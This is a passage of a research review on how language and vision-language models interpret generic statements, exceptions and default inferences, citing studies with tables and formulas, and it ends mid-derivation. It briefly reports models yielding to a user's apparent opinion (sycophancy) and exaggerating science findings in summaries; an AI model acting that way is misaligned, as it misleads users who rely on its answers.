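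$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid \text{all the text before } t_i)$$

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the tokens after the verb. "Tigers have stripes" has only one, "stripes". Suppose a model gives it a probability of 0.50 after "all tigers have", 0.40 after "most tigers have", 0.10 after "some tigers have" and 0.45 after "tigers have". The surprisals are 0.69, 0.92, 2.30 and 0.80, so "all" fits best.

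In three Mistral models, the best-fitting version was most often the one the writer had used. When the researchers removed the bare version from the options, "all" and "most" each fitted about 40% of the generics best, and "some" fitted about 18%. They call the "some" group weak generics, and suggest that almost a fifth of the generics people write hold for only some members of the kind. Most of these weak generics aren't about dangers, unlike the mosquito examples that philosophers usually discuss.

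That estimate is reliable only if the method is sound, and a few of the examples are odd. One supposedly weak generic is "Ocean currents carry water over long distances", which seems true of ocean currents in general. Adding "some" may also make a phrase more predictable for reasons of style.

Context affected generics more than it affected sentences with quantity words. The method was noticeably better at recognizing that the writer had used no quantity word when it was given the text just before the generic, but text from an unrelated document didn't help. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues conclude that generics depend on context in a way that "all", "most" and "some" do not. A simpler possibility is that generics tend to come in groups, as in an encyclopedia article, so the preceding sentences show what style to expect.

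Abassy and colleagues used the same approach to check their ratings, measuring how predictable each property was after the kind's name alone, such as "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes". Predictability correlated with people's acceptability ratings at 0.39 to 0.46, compared with 0.51 to 0.84 for the models' answers. Surprisal also depends on word frequency and length, which have nothing to do with whether a generic is true. Still, in all six small models the interaction between prevalence and cue validity again had the same direction as in people, though it was too weak to be significant. The best-fitting quantity word also varied with prevalence, with "all" for the most common properties and "some" for the rarest.

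### Whether any quantity word fits

Most linguists think that a generic contains a silent quantity word. If so, it should behave somewhat like a sentence with a spoken one. *Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model probabilities to compare thousands of natural generics with quantified sentences. The probabilities reflected many known facts about the meanings of quantity words, which suggests that the method can detect such meanings. They also showed that generics are distributed differently from their quantified counterparts. The researchers conclude that generics are not quantified sentences. Abassy and colleagues summarize the argument as the claim that no single quantifier preserves a generic's meaning.

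The conclusion fits Leslie's view that generics express a default way of generalizing, and it fits the failure of "most" and "all normal" to explain "ducks lay eggs". But linguists who believe in Gen, a silent word in generic sentences, can reply that they never took it to mean "all" or "most". According to *MGen* (2025), which describes a collection of millions of natural generics, the standard view gives Gen a role similar to an adverb such as "usually". If Gen had a meaning of its own, generics would also differ from every spoken alternative.

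Context also makes it difficult to infer meanings from probabilities. A writer who chooses "most ravens are black" over "ravens are black" has often just mentioned the exceptions or is about to. The two sentences would therefore appear in different contexts, and a language model would assign them different probabilities, even if they were true in exactly the same circumstances.

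## All ducks lay eggs and penguins fly: how text-only models handle exceptions

A model that accepts "birds fly" can go wrong about penguins in two ways. It can accept "all birds fly", which is generic overgeneralization, the mistake many people make with "all ducks lay eggs". It can also draw the default inference that a particular penguin flies and fail to drop it. A model can make either mistake without the other. For example, it might accept "all birds fly" but correctly answer no when asked whether a penguin can fly.

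Research on individual birds is more relevant than research on "all" to the mistake of giving a lioness a mane, because that mistake is about an individual. The research on "all" matters mainly because a model that treats "lions have manes" as "all lions have manes" rules out lions without manes. Most of that research used models from 2018 to 2023, which are far weaker than current ones.

### Filling in the blank

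BERT and RoBERTa can predict a hidden word anywhere in a sentence. In *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ralethe and Buys (2022) used this ability to find which words the two models would put in front of a generic. For "___ lions have manes", BERT's top five predictions were "all", "most", "some", "every" and "many". RoBERTa's were "some", "most", "all", "many" and "even".

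They repeated this with thousands of sentences about animals and measured how high the quantity words ranked. The score for a sentence is 1 divided by the rank, so a quantity word in first place scores 1 and one in fourth place scores 0.25. The average over all *N* sentences is the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

BERT and RoBERTa both scored about 0.33 on 5,884 sentences about properties that a minority of a kind's members have, which is the score they would get if a quantity word always ranked third. On 8,750 sentences about properties that most members have, BERT scored 0.34 and RoBERTa 0.43.

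Ralethe and Buys took these scores as evidence of overgeneralization, but they counted "some", "few", "many" and "most" as well as "all" and "every". Allaway and colleagues object that "some ducks lay eggs" is true, so it is not an overgeneralization. The position of the blank is also a problem, because only a few types of word fit in front of "lions have manes", and quantity words are among the most common of them.

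Ralethe and Buys then trained the models further on about 400,000 facts about animals, and all the scores fell to around 0.14 or 0.15. The new guesses about lions suggest that a better grasp of exceptions wasn't the only reason. RoBERTa's first guess was now "male", which is right, but its second and third were "mountain" and "sea". Neither fits, because mountain lions don't have manes and sea lions aren't lions. The extra facts may simply have taught the models more words that go with "lions", which pushed the quantity words down the list. After the extra training, BERT still ranked "manes" second as a completion of "most lions have ___", and RoBERTa ranked it third.

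### Some whales are mammals

In *Quantifying Generalizations*, Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2024) collected 1,837 sentences and determined which quantity word best suits each one, mostly from earlier studies of people's judgments. They then gave two newer models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, a more direct choice by asking them to pick the most truthful version of each sentence.

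| Best word | Example | Llama 2 correct | Mistral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Unicycles clean dishes | 28% | 69% |
| Few | Smugglers transport umbrellas | 9% | 0% |
| Some | Oranges are used for juice | 75% | 82% |
| Most | Clocks are round | 20% | 0% |
| All | Whales are mammals | 0% | 16% |

Both models chose "some" far too often. Llama 2 never chose "all" for sentences like "whales are mammals", which is the reverse of overgeneralization. The instruction may partly explain this, because it asked for the most truthful sentence, and "some whales are mammals" is a safe answer that is also true.

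When the researchers supplied the generic as a premise, as in "birds fly, therefore...", both models chose "most" and "all" more often, and "no" and "few" much less often. Similarly, people who read a generic in the lorch experiments concluded that nearly all lorches had the property. The comparison is loose, because the models' sentences were about real kinds, such as birds, and the models could also draw on what they had learned about them.

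Collacciani and colleagues also measured surprisal. "No unicycles clean dishes" should be less surprising than "all unicycles clean dishes", but it usually wasn't. Sentences with "some", "most" and "all" tended to have the lowest surprisal whether or not they made sense.

That does not necessarily undermine the work of Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues, who used surprisal to find the best quantity word for a generic. They measured only the words after the verb, while Collacciani and colleagues averaged over the whole sentence, including the quantity word, so a common opening word like "some" lowers the average whatever follows it. Collacciani and colleagues add that people's brain responses while reading are also more sensitive to whether a statement is typical than to its quantity word, even though people judge the same sentences correctly afterwards.

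### Collecting exceptions

To test whether a model accepts "all birds can fly" despite the penguins, researchers need to check whether it accepts the exception as well. Doing this for thousands of generics requires a large collection of exceptions. Allaway and colleagues generated one automatically, starting from 16,655 generics, of which about 15,000 were about animals:

1. They turned each generic into prompts for GPT-3. One began "Generally, birds can fly. However, some birds cannot fly. These include:". Another asked for circumstances in which birds can't fly.
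2. GPT-3 continued the lists, and a program turned the items into sentences such as "ostriches are not able to fly" and "birds that have a broken wing are not able to fly". It discarded items that didn't fit the pattern.
3. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether each sentence was true. In a check against human judgments of 500 sentences, 89% of those it labeled true really were true, and it caught 79% of the false ones.
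4. Other trained models removed sentences that were true but irrelevant, and ranked the rest.

In the third step, the researchers first changed each sentence to the singular because GPT-3.5-Turbo struggled to judge bare plurals such as "ostriches can't fly". The model therefore had trouble with generics even without the word "all".

The result was 369,835 sentences, of which 139,018 are examples that support a generic and 230,817 are what Allaway and colleagues call exceptions. Their definition of an exception is unusually broad. If someone says "*birds* can fly", stressing the first word, they may mean that birds rather than other animals can fly, and then bats are an exception. If the stress falls on the property, as in "moose have *winter coats*", then "moose have hooves" is an exception. Only 44,724 sentences describe exceptions in the ordinary sense, meaning members of the kind that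 lack the property. These were the most reliable, with human judges approving 94% of a sample of 154.

### Accepting "all" along with the exception

Allaway and colleagues used the ordinary exceptions to test GPT-3, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2. In one test, the model had to name the five best quantity words to fill a blank before a generic, and any answer containing "all" or "every" counted as overgeneralization. This criterion was loose because English has only a handful of common quantity words, so a list of five is quite likely to include "all", even if the model puts it last.

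When the prompt mentioned an exception, as in "Birds can fly. However, penguins cannot fly. Therefore, ___ birds can fly", GPT-4 filled the blank with "all" or "every" much less often, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 did so more often. GPT-4 may have done better partly because it had more ways to state the exception precisely. It produced 146 phrases such as "only female" and "only fertile", while each of the other two models produced fewer than 50.

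A second test was closer to the experiments with people. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for a yes or no to "all birds can fly" and, in a separate prompt, to "penguins cannot fly", using 1,000 generics with three exceptions each. The models correctly rejected the universal and accepted the exception about 71% of the time. Not knowing the exception could explain only about 2% of cases. In roughly a quarter of cases, a model accepted both sentences, although they contradict each other.

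It seems that a model can have the right information about penguins and still accept a false statement about all birds. People sometimes do this too, as Leslie and colleagues found with male ducks. Llama 2 got only 26% right, and many of its other answers were hard to interpret because it often rejected both sentences or produced something that was neither yes nor no.

### Claims about statins

Newer models may still read too much into generics. *Generics in science communication*, published in April 2026, compared how laypeople, scientists, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek interpret scientific generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged such claims more generalizable and more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still.

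The models applied the generic claim about statins to more people than most scientists did. This differs from the error of accepting "all ducks lay eggs", because nobody asked the models to endorse a sentence with "all". How far the claim extends depends on who took part in the trials, so there is no single right answer, but the scientists presumably have a better idea of how such sentences come about.

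The same tendency affects what models write. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin‐Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models tended to leave out details that limited the conclusions, and asking for accuracy didn't solve the problem. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse than older models. One suggested reason is that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. If that is right, the problem comes partly from the training that follows next-word prediction, and more text or a bigger model wouldn't fix it.

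### Tweety the penguin

The standard example of a default inference in AI research is about a bird named Tweety. Given that birds fly and Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety doesn't fly, even though nothing in the original information was wrong.

Reasoning of this type is called defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that a defeasible argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so its premises can be true and its conclusion false. Deductive reasoning, as in mathematics, never requires anyone to withdraw a conclusion because of an extra premise. If a set of premises Γ entails a conclusion φ, then Γ together with any further premises Δ still entails it:

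$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash \varphi, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \Delta \vdash \varphi$$

Logicians call this property monotonicity, and they call reasoning that lacks it nonmonotonic.

Tweety's case also needs a rule for settling conflicts, because "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" both apply to Tweety. The usual rule is to follow the statement about the narrower kind. Penguins are a kind of bird, so "penguins don't fly" takes priority over "birds fly". By the same rule, "lionesses don't have manes" takes priority over "lions have manes".

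Sometimes an individual belongs to two kinds, and neither is narrower than the other. In a well-known puzzle, Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The sensible response is to draw no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist.

### One exception affects the others

Allaway and colleagues tested default inferences with invented subtypes, so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In one question, they told the model that sheep have horns and that a Yeb is a sheep, then asked whether it logically follows that a Yeb has horns. In another version, they added that sheep whose horns have been removed for safety reasons don't have horns. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

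| Model | No exception mentioned | Exception mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 94.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 88.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 72.7% |

The phrase "logically follows" means deduction, and by that standard the right answer is no in both columns, because a Yeb could be a sheep without horns. Under default reasoning, the right answer is yes in both, because nothing suggests that a Yeb is one of the dehorned sheep. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo are inconsistent by either standard, because they treated an exception about some sheep as a reason for doubt about a different sheep.

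More charitably, the models may have learned from human text to let the exceptions they read about affect their inferences. In conversation, people usually mention things because they are relevant, so bringing up dehorned sheep might hint that a Yeb is one. Studies by Renée Elio and Jeffry Pelletier found that people's default inferences also depend on which exceptions they hear about and how many.

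That explanation works less well for Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, who added statements that supported a generic or had nothing to do with it. They tested seven open models with up to 13 billion weights, or somewhat more in the case of Mixtral, which combines several smaller networks. The prompt presented a conversation in which the model had already agreed that "birds fly" was true. The user then made another statement and asked the same question again. The new statement could be any of the following:

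- an exception, such as "penguins don't fly"
- a supporting example, such as "owls fly"
- a statement about something else, such as "hoes can be used to cut grass"

The answer should still be yes in all three cases. The researchers used about 650 everyday generics, along with 260 abstract pairs of the form "birds have property P" and "eagles do not have property P".

Exceptions significantly reduced agreement in all seven models. On the abstract sentences, agreement dropped to zero in four of them. Leidinger and colleagues conclude that the models' reaction to exceptions is in line with human nonmonotonic reasoning, but this seems inconsistent with their own description of that reasoning. They say that people keep believing "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, and that only a classical reasoner, who treats the generic as a universal, would give it up. The inconsistency is less clear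 for the abstract sentences, because someone who knows nothing about property P except that eagles lack it has some reason to doubt that birds have it.

There is no such reason with the other two types of statement, but agreement still fell significantly. After a supporting example, only three of the seven models still accepted more than 90% of the abstract generics, and Mixtral accepted fewer than 10%. After an irrelevant statement, four models accepted fewer than half of the everyday generics, though they had accepted all of them before. Only OpenHermes stayed above 85% on both sets.

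A possible explanation is that the models reacted to being asked the same question twice. People who repeat a question after getting an answer often think the answer was wrong, and models are known to give in to a user's apparent opinion, a tendency called sycophancy. If the repeated question triggered sycophancy, the experiment measures how firmly the models hold to an answer more than how they understand generics.

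### Twenty patterns of inference

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) avoided repeated questions and tested many more forms of argument. It gave 28 models 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the puzzles about Tweety and Nixon, with 20 instances of each. The closest earlier work, *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025), tested 12 models on five rules, using a benchmark of about 95,000 questions on whether a subtype inherits a property from its parent type.

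Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored the models against expert judgments from the literature. On 15 uncontroversial patterns, where guessing would score 50%, Claude 3 Opus got 96.5% right and GPT-4 got 93.5%. Seven models scored near 50%, and three scored far below it. The models gave very similar answers when the questions were about invented kinds, such as "zarpies live in the ocean", so they were responding to the form of the argument and not just to familiar facts about animals.

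The table gives average scores over all 28 models for five types of question.

| Premises | Question | Right answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety doesn't fly. | Can we defeasibly infer that Tweety flies? | No | 87.0% |
| Dogs have a tail. David is a dog. | Can we defeasibly infer that David has a tail? | Yes | 80.5% |
| Dogs have a tail. David and Chuck are dogs, but Chuck is missing his tail. | Can we defeasibly infer that David has one? | Yes | 59.2% |
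| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | No | 25.1% |
| *All* cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 74.8% |

The models did best when the premises included a statement that the individual lacked the property. This case is easy because the answer is in the text, but it is also the closest match to the lioness. A model told in text that a lion has no mane will rarely answer that it has one. So when a model makes that mistake with a clear photograph, an inability to cancel a default is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

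Chuck's missing tail lowered the average score for David from 80.5% to 59.2%. This is the same problem as with the sheep, but the exception here is a single named dog, which is even less relevant to any other dog.

The failure on the cat question shows how the two types of error can overlap. On average, the models answered yes about 75% of the time, whether the premise was "cats are cute" or "all cats are cute". Either they took the generic to be a universal, or they didn't distinguish a reasonable conclusion from a guaranteed one. A general tendency to answer yes could also have contributed, but it can't have been very strong, because the same models usually answered no about Tweety.

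People might not do much better on this question. Kirkpatrick and Sterken didn't test any people, and someone without training in logic may not know what "deductively follow" means. The unusual word "defeasibly" could also have affected the models' answers. When the researchers reworded the question about David and Chuck in several ways, some versions produced almost the same pattern of answers across models and others produced a very different one. The order of the premises sometimes affected the answers too, although it makes no logical difference.

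### Thinking step by step

Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers usually helps with mathematics. Here it often made things worse. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% when answering directly, step-by-step reasoning lowered the score by an average of 11 percentage points. The effect varied enormously:

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | 95.7% |
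| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.1% | 36.6% |
| Code Llama 34B | 6.5% | 69.3% |

Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models and found several recurring mistakes. Some answers treated a generic as a universal, so that any exception refuted it. Others applied a standard of proof when the question required only a reasonable conclusion. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked whether a hummingbird named Henry drinks nectar, given that another hummingbird doesn't. It answered no after writing that Henry *likely* drinks nectar and that the inference was defeasible, meaning its conclusion could turn out to be false.

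Gemini 1.5 Flash had the right expectation but gave the wrong answer because it misunderstood the question. Such misunderstandings may account for many of the points lost through step-by-step reasoning. That would make the drop less worrying than it looks, because someone who asks a chatbot whether Henry drinks nectar won't use the word "defeasibly", and "probably" would be a good answer.

The drop was also smaller or absent in several of the more capable models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and two versions of GPT-4o all stayed within one point of their direct scores or improved. This matters because many current models reason step by step by default.

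### Models from 2026

All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier. Their scores correlated (0.72) with their general quality, as measured by users' votes in an online comparison of chatbots, so current models would probably do better on these one-step problems. Models still make errors on harder versions. *DERELAB* (2026) describes a program that generates conversations in which new facts arrive one turn at a time, such as first that Tweety is a bird and only later that Tweety is a penguin. A formal method verifies the right answer at every turn, so researchers can see exactly where a model goes wrong. Failure rates depended on both the complexity of the problem and the type of reasoning.

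Tests with *DERELAB* found that nearly all the current models examined showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits an existing belief. A model with this bias would be slow to give up "Tweety flies" after learning that Tweety is a penguin. The older models in Leidinger and colleagues' study instead abandoned correct answers for no good reason. The tasks may explain this difference as well as the models, because repeating a question encourages a model to change its answer, while a long conversation gives its belief time to become fixed.

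The tests also showed that models sometimes contain the right answer but don't output it. A wrong answer about a penguin therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the information. It may have failed to use it, much as GPT-4 could answer that penguins can't fly and also that all birds can.

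## Bears are daxable: applying a statement about a kind to an animal in a picture

Models have already read a great deal about penguins, so when one answers a question about them, it is hard to tell how much a sentence in the prompt influenced its answer. Invented properties avoid this problem. No model has learned whether bears are daxable, because the word has no meaning. If a model is more likely to call a pictured bear daxable after reading "all bears are daxable" than after reading "some bears are daxable", the difference must come from the sentence.

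### Children and adults

Psychologists designed this test for people. In 2002, Susan Gelman, Jon Star and Jonathan Flukes told four-year-olds and adults new facts about familiar animals, such as bears. They worded each fact with "all", with "some" or as a generic. The participants then judged whether the fact applied to a particular animal in a picture. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, both age groups applied the fact to the pictured animal most after "all", less after the generic and least after "some".

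Participants who read the generic as "all" or "some" would have treated it like the sentence containing that word. The result fell between those for the two sentences, which suggests that participants read the generic neither way, although an average could also fall in the middle if some read it as "all" and others as "some".

Gelman and two other psychologists later summarized the 2002 finding by saying that children take generics to be broad in scope but tolerant of exceptions. *Children's Developing Intuitions About the Truth Conditions and Implications of Novel Generics* (Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen, 2015) tested this with invented animals. In one study, 24 preschoolers saw pictures of six animals, of which none, two, four or all six had a feature such as spots, and said whether a sentence such as "Crullets have spots" was right or wrong. Like adults, they accepted generics at a wide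 range of prevalence levels. In a second study, preschoolers who heard a generic about an unfamiliar animal concluded that nearly all of the animals had the feature. So children already show, at about age four, the asymmetry that Cimpian and colleagues found in adults with the lorches. But even children aged 7 to 11 didn't understand "most" the way adults do.

### Choosing the models

Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated the 2002 experiment with vision-language models. Gelman, Star and Flukes had first checked that their participants could recognize the animals and understood "all" and "some". In the new study, ten models with about 2 to 8 billion weights each took similar pretests.

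The recognition pretest covered 1,222 categories of animals and objects, with five photographs of each. For a photograph of an aardvark, the researchers asked separately whether it contained an aardvark, a cougar (chosen for its visual similarity), a panda (another animal) or stained glass (chosen at random). The table shows how often six of the models answered correctly for all five photographs of a category. The last column gives the share of categories for which a model got all 20 questions right.

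| Model | Object in the picture | Similar object | Random object | All 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 97.5% | 26.6% | 78.0% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 35.8% | 58.9% | 90.0% | 17.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 91.0% | 40.5% | 90.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 98.3% | 72.4% | 97.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 95.4% | 75.4% | 97.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 93.3% | 77.5% | 97.5% | 66.2% |

LLaVA-1.5 tended to answer yes even when the researchers asked about something similar to the object in the picture, so its results would have looked excellent if they had asked only about the object itself. LLaVA-1.6 had the same weakness. It is also called LLaVA-NeXT, and it is the model that did so badly on untypical things in Frank and Allaway's test. A model like this might answer that a lioness has a mane partly because it answers yes to any question that mentions something plausible.

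The other pretest was about quantity words. Some of its questions came with a picture, for example of five blue blocks and three orange ones, and asked whether all or some of the blocks were blue. The researchers generated the pictures in pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and threw out 60 of the 200 pairs after checking them by eye. Other questions were short word problems, such as one about 20 blocks on a table, 12 red and 8 blue.

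Many models failed on what looks like the easiest case, which was saying whether all the blocks were red when all 20 were. Several did no better than chance. They did much better when the right answer was no, so they seem to have been biased against agreeing to "all". Only the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL (with about 4 and 8 billion weights) were nearly perfect on every type of question, with and without pictures.

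The main experiment therefore used only these two models, which come from the same developer and are very similar. Because the pretest selected for models that treat "all" and "some" differently, they were likely to do so in the main experiment too. The pretest didn't select for any particular treatment of generics, so the models' response to "bears are daxable" is more informative than their responses to "all" and "some".

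### Sixty thousand questions

Padmanabhan and colleagues chose 50 animate and 50 inanimate categories from those that both models had recognized without a mistake. They invented some properties using nonsense words, such as "are daxable", "have feps" and "can gek", and others that sounded scientific, such as having the T9 hormone for animals or being made of bergentium for objects. Each kind had ten properties, five of each type.

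A typical item showed a photograph of a bear with the text "Suppose all bears are daxable. Is this bear daxable?" The other versions replaced "all bears" with "bears" or "some bears". The 100 categories, ten properties, four prompt wordings and three sentence types made 12,000 combinations, and using five photographs of each category made 60,000 items with images. The researchers also ran the 12,000 combinations without a picture, asking about "my bear" instead of "this bear".

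In both models, the relative probability of yes was highest on average after "all", lower after the generic and lowest after "some", with and without pictures. Gelman, Star and Flukes found the same order in people.

The order doesn't determine how the models would actually answer. Average probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 would fit it, and so would 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10. With the first set, a model would usually answer yes whatever the sentence was, and with the second it would nearly always answer no after "some". The models therefore match people in how they rank the wordings, but people and models could still differ a lot in how strongly each wording affects their answers.

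The model also had little need for the photographs. A hormone isn't visible in a photograph, so the picture neither supported nor contradicted the sentence. The model didn't have to recognize the animal either, because the question called it "this bear". It could have answered from the text alone, which may be why removing the pictures left the order unchanged. Asking "is this animal daxable?" would have been a stricter test, because the model would have had to connect the picture with the word "bears".

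### Bears and bergentium

A model was less likely to apply a generic about objects to a pictured object than a generic about animals to a pictured animal. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that people use generics mostly for animate things, so a model may have learned to draw stronger conclusions from those generics. Caregivers' speech in Yu and colleagues' study fits this pattern of use, but in children's books the difference between animate and inanimate things was small.

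The properties could also explain the result. The scientific-sounding ones for animals were things like hormones and enzymes, which members of a species normally share. Those for objects mostly concerned materials and magnetism, which often vary within a kind. One kettle is steel and another is plastic, so "kettles are made of bergentium" is weaker evidence about the next kettle, as Tessler and Goodman's model would predict. The nonsense properties were the same for animals and objects, so comparing only those would help separate the two explanations. As far as Padmanabhan and colleagues know, nobody has tried this type of experiment on people with inanimate kinds, so there is also no human result to compare with.

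### Meaning and wording inside the model

The three types of sentence affected the answers differently, but that leaves open how the model represents them. It might keep "all bears" and "some bears" apart only as different strings of words, or it might group sentences by what they allow a reader to conclude. To investigate, Padmanabhan and colleagues added a second wording for each type:

| Type | First wording | Second wording |
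|---|---|---|
| All | All bears are daxable | Every bear is daxable |
| Generic | Bears are daxable | A bear is daxable |
| Some | Some bears are daxable | Certain bears are daxable |

The researchers gave Qwen3-VL 8B 250 sentences in each of the six wordings, all about animate kinds and nonsense properties, with no picture or question. At each of the model's 36 layers, they recorded the hidden state at the last token. Each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so they used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the hidden states differed most, so that each sentence could be plotted as a point in two dimensions.

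In the early layers, the points on the map were mostly jumbled together. From about layer 13 they began to group by meaning, and at layer 18 they formed three clear groups rather than the six separate clusters expected if the model tracked only wording. In these groups, "every" overlapped "all", "certain" overlapped "some", and "a bear" overlapped "bears". The groups moved closer together again in later layers, but sentences with similar meanings stayed nearest to each other.

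Grammar can't easily explain this grouping. "Every bear is daxable" and "a bear is daxable" are both singular and differ by one word, but the model grouped each with a plural sentence of similar meaning.

The maps still don't show that the grouping causes the model's answers. A model can contain information that it doesn't use, and the maps show only two directions, a tiny part of a hidden state. The researchers also cite a warning that such maps can favor some features over others. The recorded sentences came without a question, so the grouping might play no role when the model answers one.

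An intervention like the one Abassy and colleagues used would be better evidence. Researchers could move the hidden state for "some bears are daxable" to where the state for "all bears are daxable" normally lies, and check whether the model becomes more likely to call the pictured bear daxable. Padmanabhan and colleagues mention causal methods as a next step, but say it isn't clear how to find the relevant parts of the model without building the distinction into the search.

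### Recognizing a bird without training on the word

In the bear experiment, the prompt included the statement about the kind, and the question named the animal. With an ordinary photograph, a model has to recognize the animal and then use whatever it learned about the kind in training. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, tested whether a model can judge a picture in this way using knowledge about categories learned from text alone, such as that crows are birds.

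Xu and colleagues built their own models to control where the knowledge came from. The image encoder, DINOv2, had learned from images without captions or labels. The language models, small versions of Qwen3, had learned from text. The researchers left the weights of both unchanged and trained only the connector between them, using questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?" The photographs came from the same collection as those in the bear experiment.

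The specific categories, such as koalas and crows, belonged to 53 higher ones, such as animals, birds and tools. In some training versions, the researchers removed some of the links between specific and higher categories, so the connector might get questions about birds with pictures of crows but not parrots. In others, they removed whole higher categories. The most extreme version removed all 53, leaving 23,250 pairs of images and questions that were only about specific categories. The researchers then showed the model new photographs and asked, for example, whether they contained a bird.

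They scored the answers with a measure called macro F1, because the numbers of yes and no questions were unequal. For one answer, such as yes, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + w + m}$$

where *c* is the number of times the model gave that answer correctly, *w* the number of times it gave it wrongly, and *m* the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for yes and no, usually multiplied by 100. The questions about mammals had 332 correct answers of yes and 149 of no. A model that always said yes would score 0.82 for yes and 0 for no, for a macro F1 of 41. Flipping a coin would give about 48.

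Even in the extreme version, the models recognized the higher categories well above chance. A model could tell that a photograph of a sparrow contained a bird even though the connector had never received a question with the word "bird". When Xu and colleagues replaced the language model with one that had random weights, the system still learned the specific categories very well but was close to chance on the higher ones. The knowledge of the higher categories must therefore have come from the language model's training on text. Using an image encoder that had been exposed to text made no significant difference.

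### Crows that look like kayaks

A simple explanation would be that the connector turns the picture into something equivalent to the word "crow", and the language model then applies the rule that crows are birds. If so, it shouldn't matter what the pictures labeled "crow" look like. Xu and colleagues tested this by scrambling the labels before training. In one version they swapped labels within higher categories, so that "crow" went with pictures of penguins. In the other they swapped them across higher categories, so that "crow" went with pictures of kayaks. The table gives the results for the largest language model they used, with 8 billion weights, when the training included no higher categories.

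| Labels during training | Macro F1 on higher categories |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Swapped within higher categories | 79.8 |
| Swapped across higher categories | 50.0 |
| (Always giving the more common answer) | 39.2 |

Swapping crows with penguins did not hurt the model's performance, but swapping crows with kayaks reduced it to roughly chance. The language model still contained the information that crows are birds, but it apparently couldn't apply it when the pictures of "birds" looked nothing alike.

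Xu and colleagues also found that the models did better on higher categories whose members look more alike. How well the language model handled a category in text didn't predict performance on that category. Text knowledge still mattered, since the models with random weights failed without it. Perhaps the language models handled most of the categories well enough in text, and the remaining differences came from the images.

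Another of their experiments is less convincing. They swapped the labels of whole higher categories, so that the names of birds went with pictures of school supplies, and the pictures of each "bird" still resembled each other as much as before. The model scored 51.5, compared with 57.5 with correct labels in the same smaller dataset. A coin flip would score about 50 here, so the model with swapped labels may have learned almost nothing about the higher categories. They describe both scores as above chance because they compare them with 34.7, the score for always giving the more common answer. The results support the idea that visual similarity helps, but they don't show that it is enough when the pictures are of the wrong things.

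These systems are also much simpler than ordinary vision-language models, which developers train on captions and many other tasks. The experiment shows that a commercial model could get this knowledge from text alone, but it doesn't need to, because it has almost certainly encountered pictures of birds together with the word "bird".

In a footnote, Xu and colleagues suggest that generic knowledge from text can also explain why a model attributes four legs to a three-legged dog. Their experiment tested categories, though, and every crow is a bird, so a model could apply its text knowledge to every crow it recognized without error. If it applied "lions have manes" to every lion, it would be wrong about every lioness.

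## A lioness without a mane: typical features expected in exceptional images

A model asked "Does this lion have a mane?" about a photograph of a lioness has to combine what it expects of lions with the evidence in the picture. Either can determine the answer if it is strong enough.

### Prior odds and evidence

The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after taking an image into account (the posterior odds) are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

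$$\frac{P(\text{mane} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{no mane} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{mane})}{P(\text{no mane})} \times \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{mane})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{no mane})}$$

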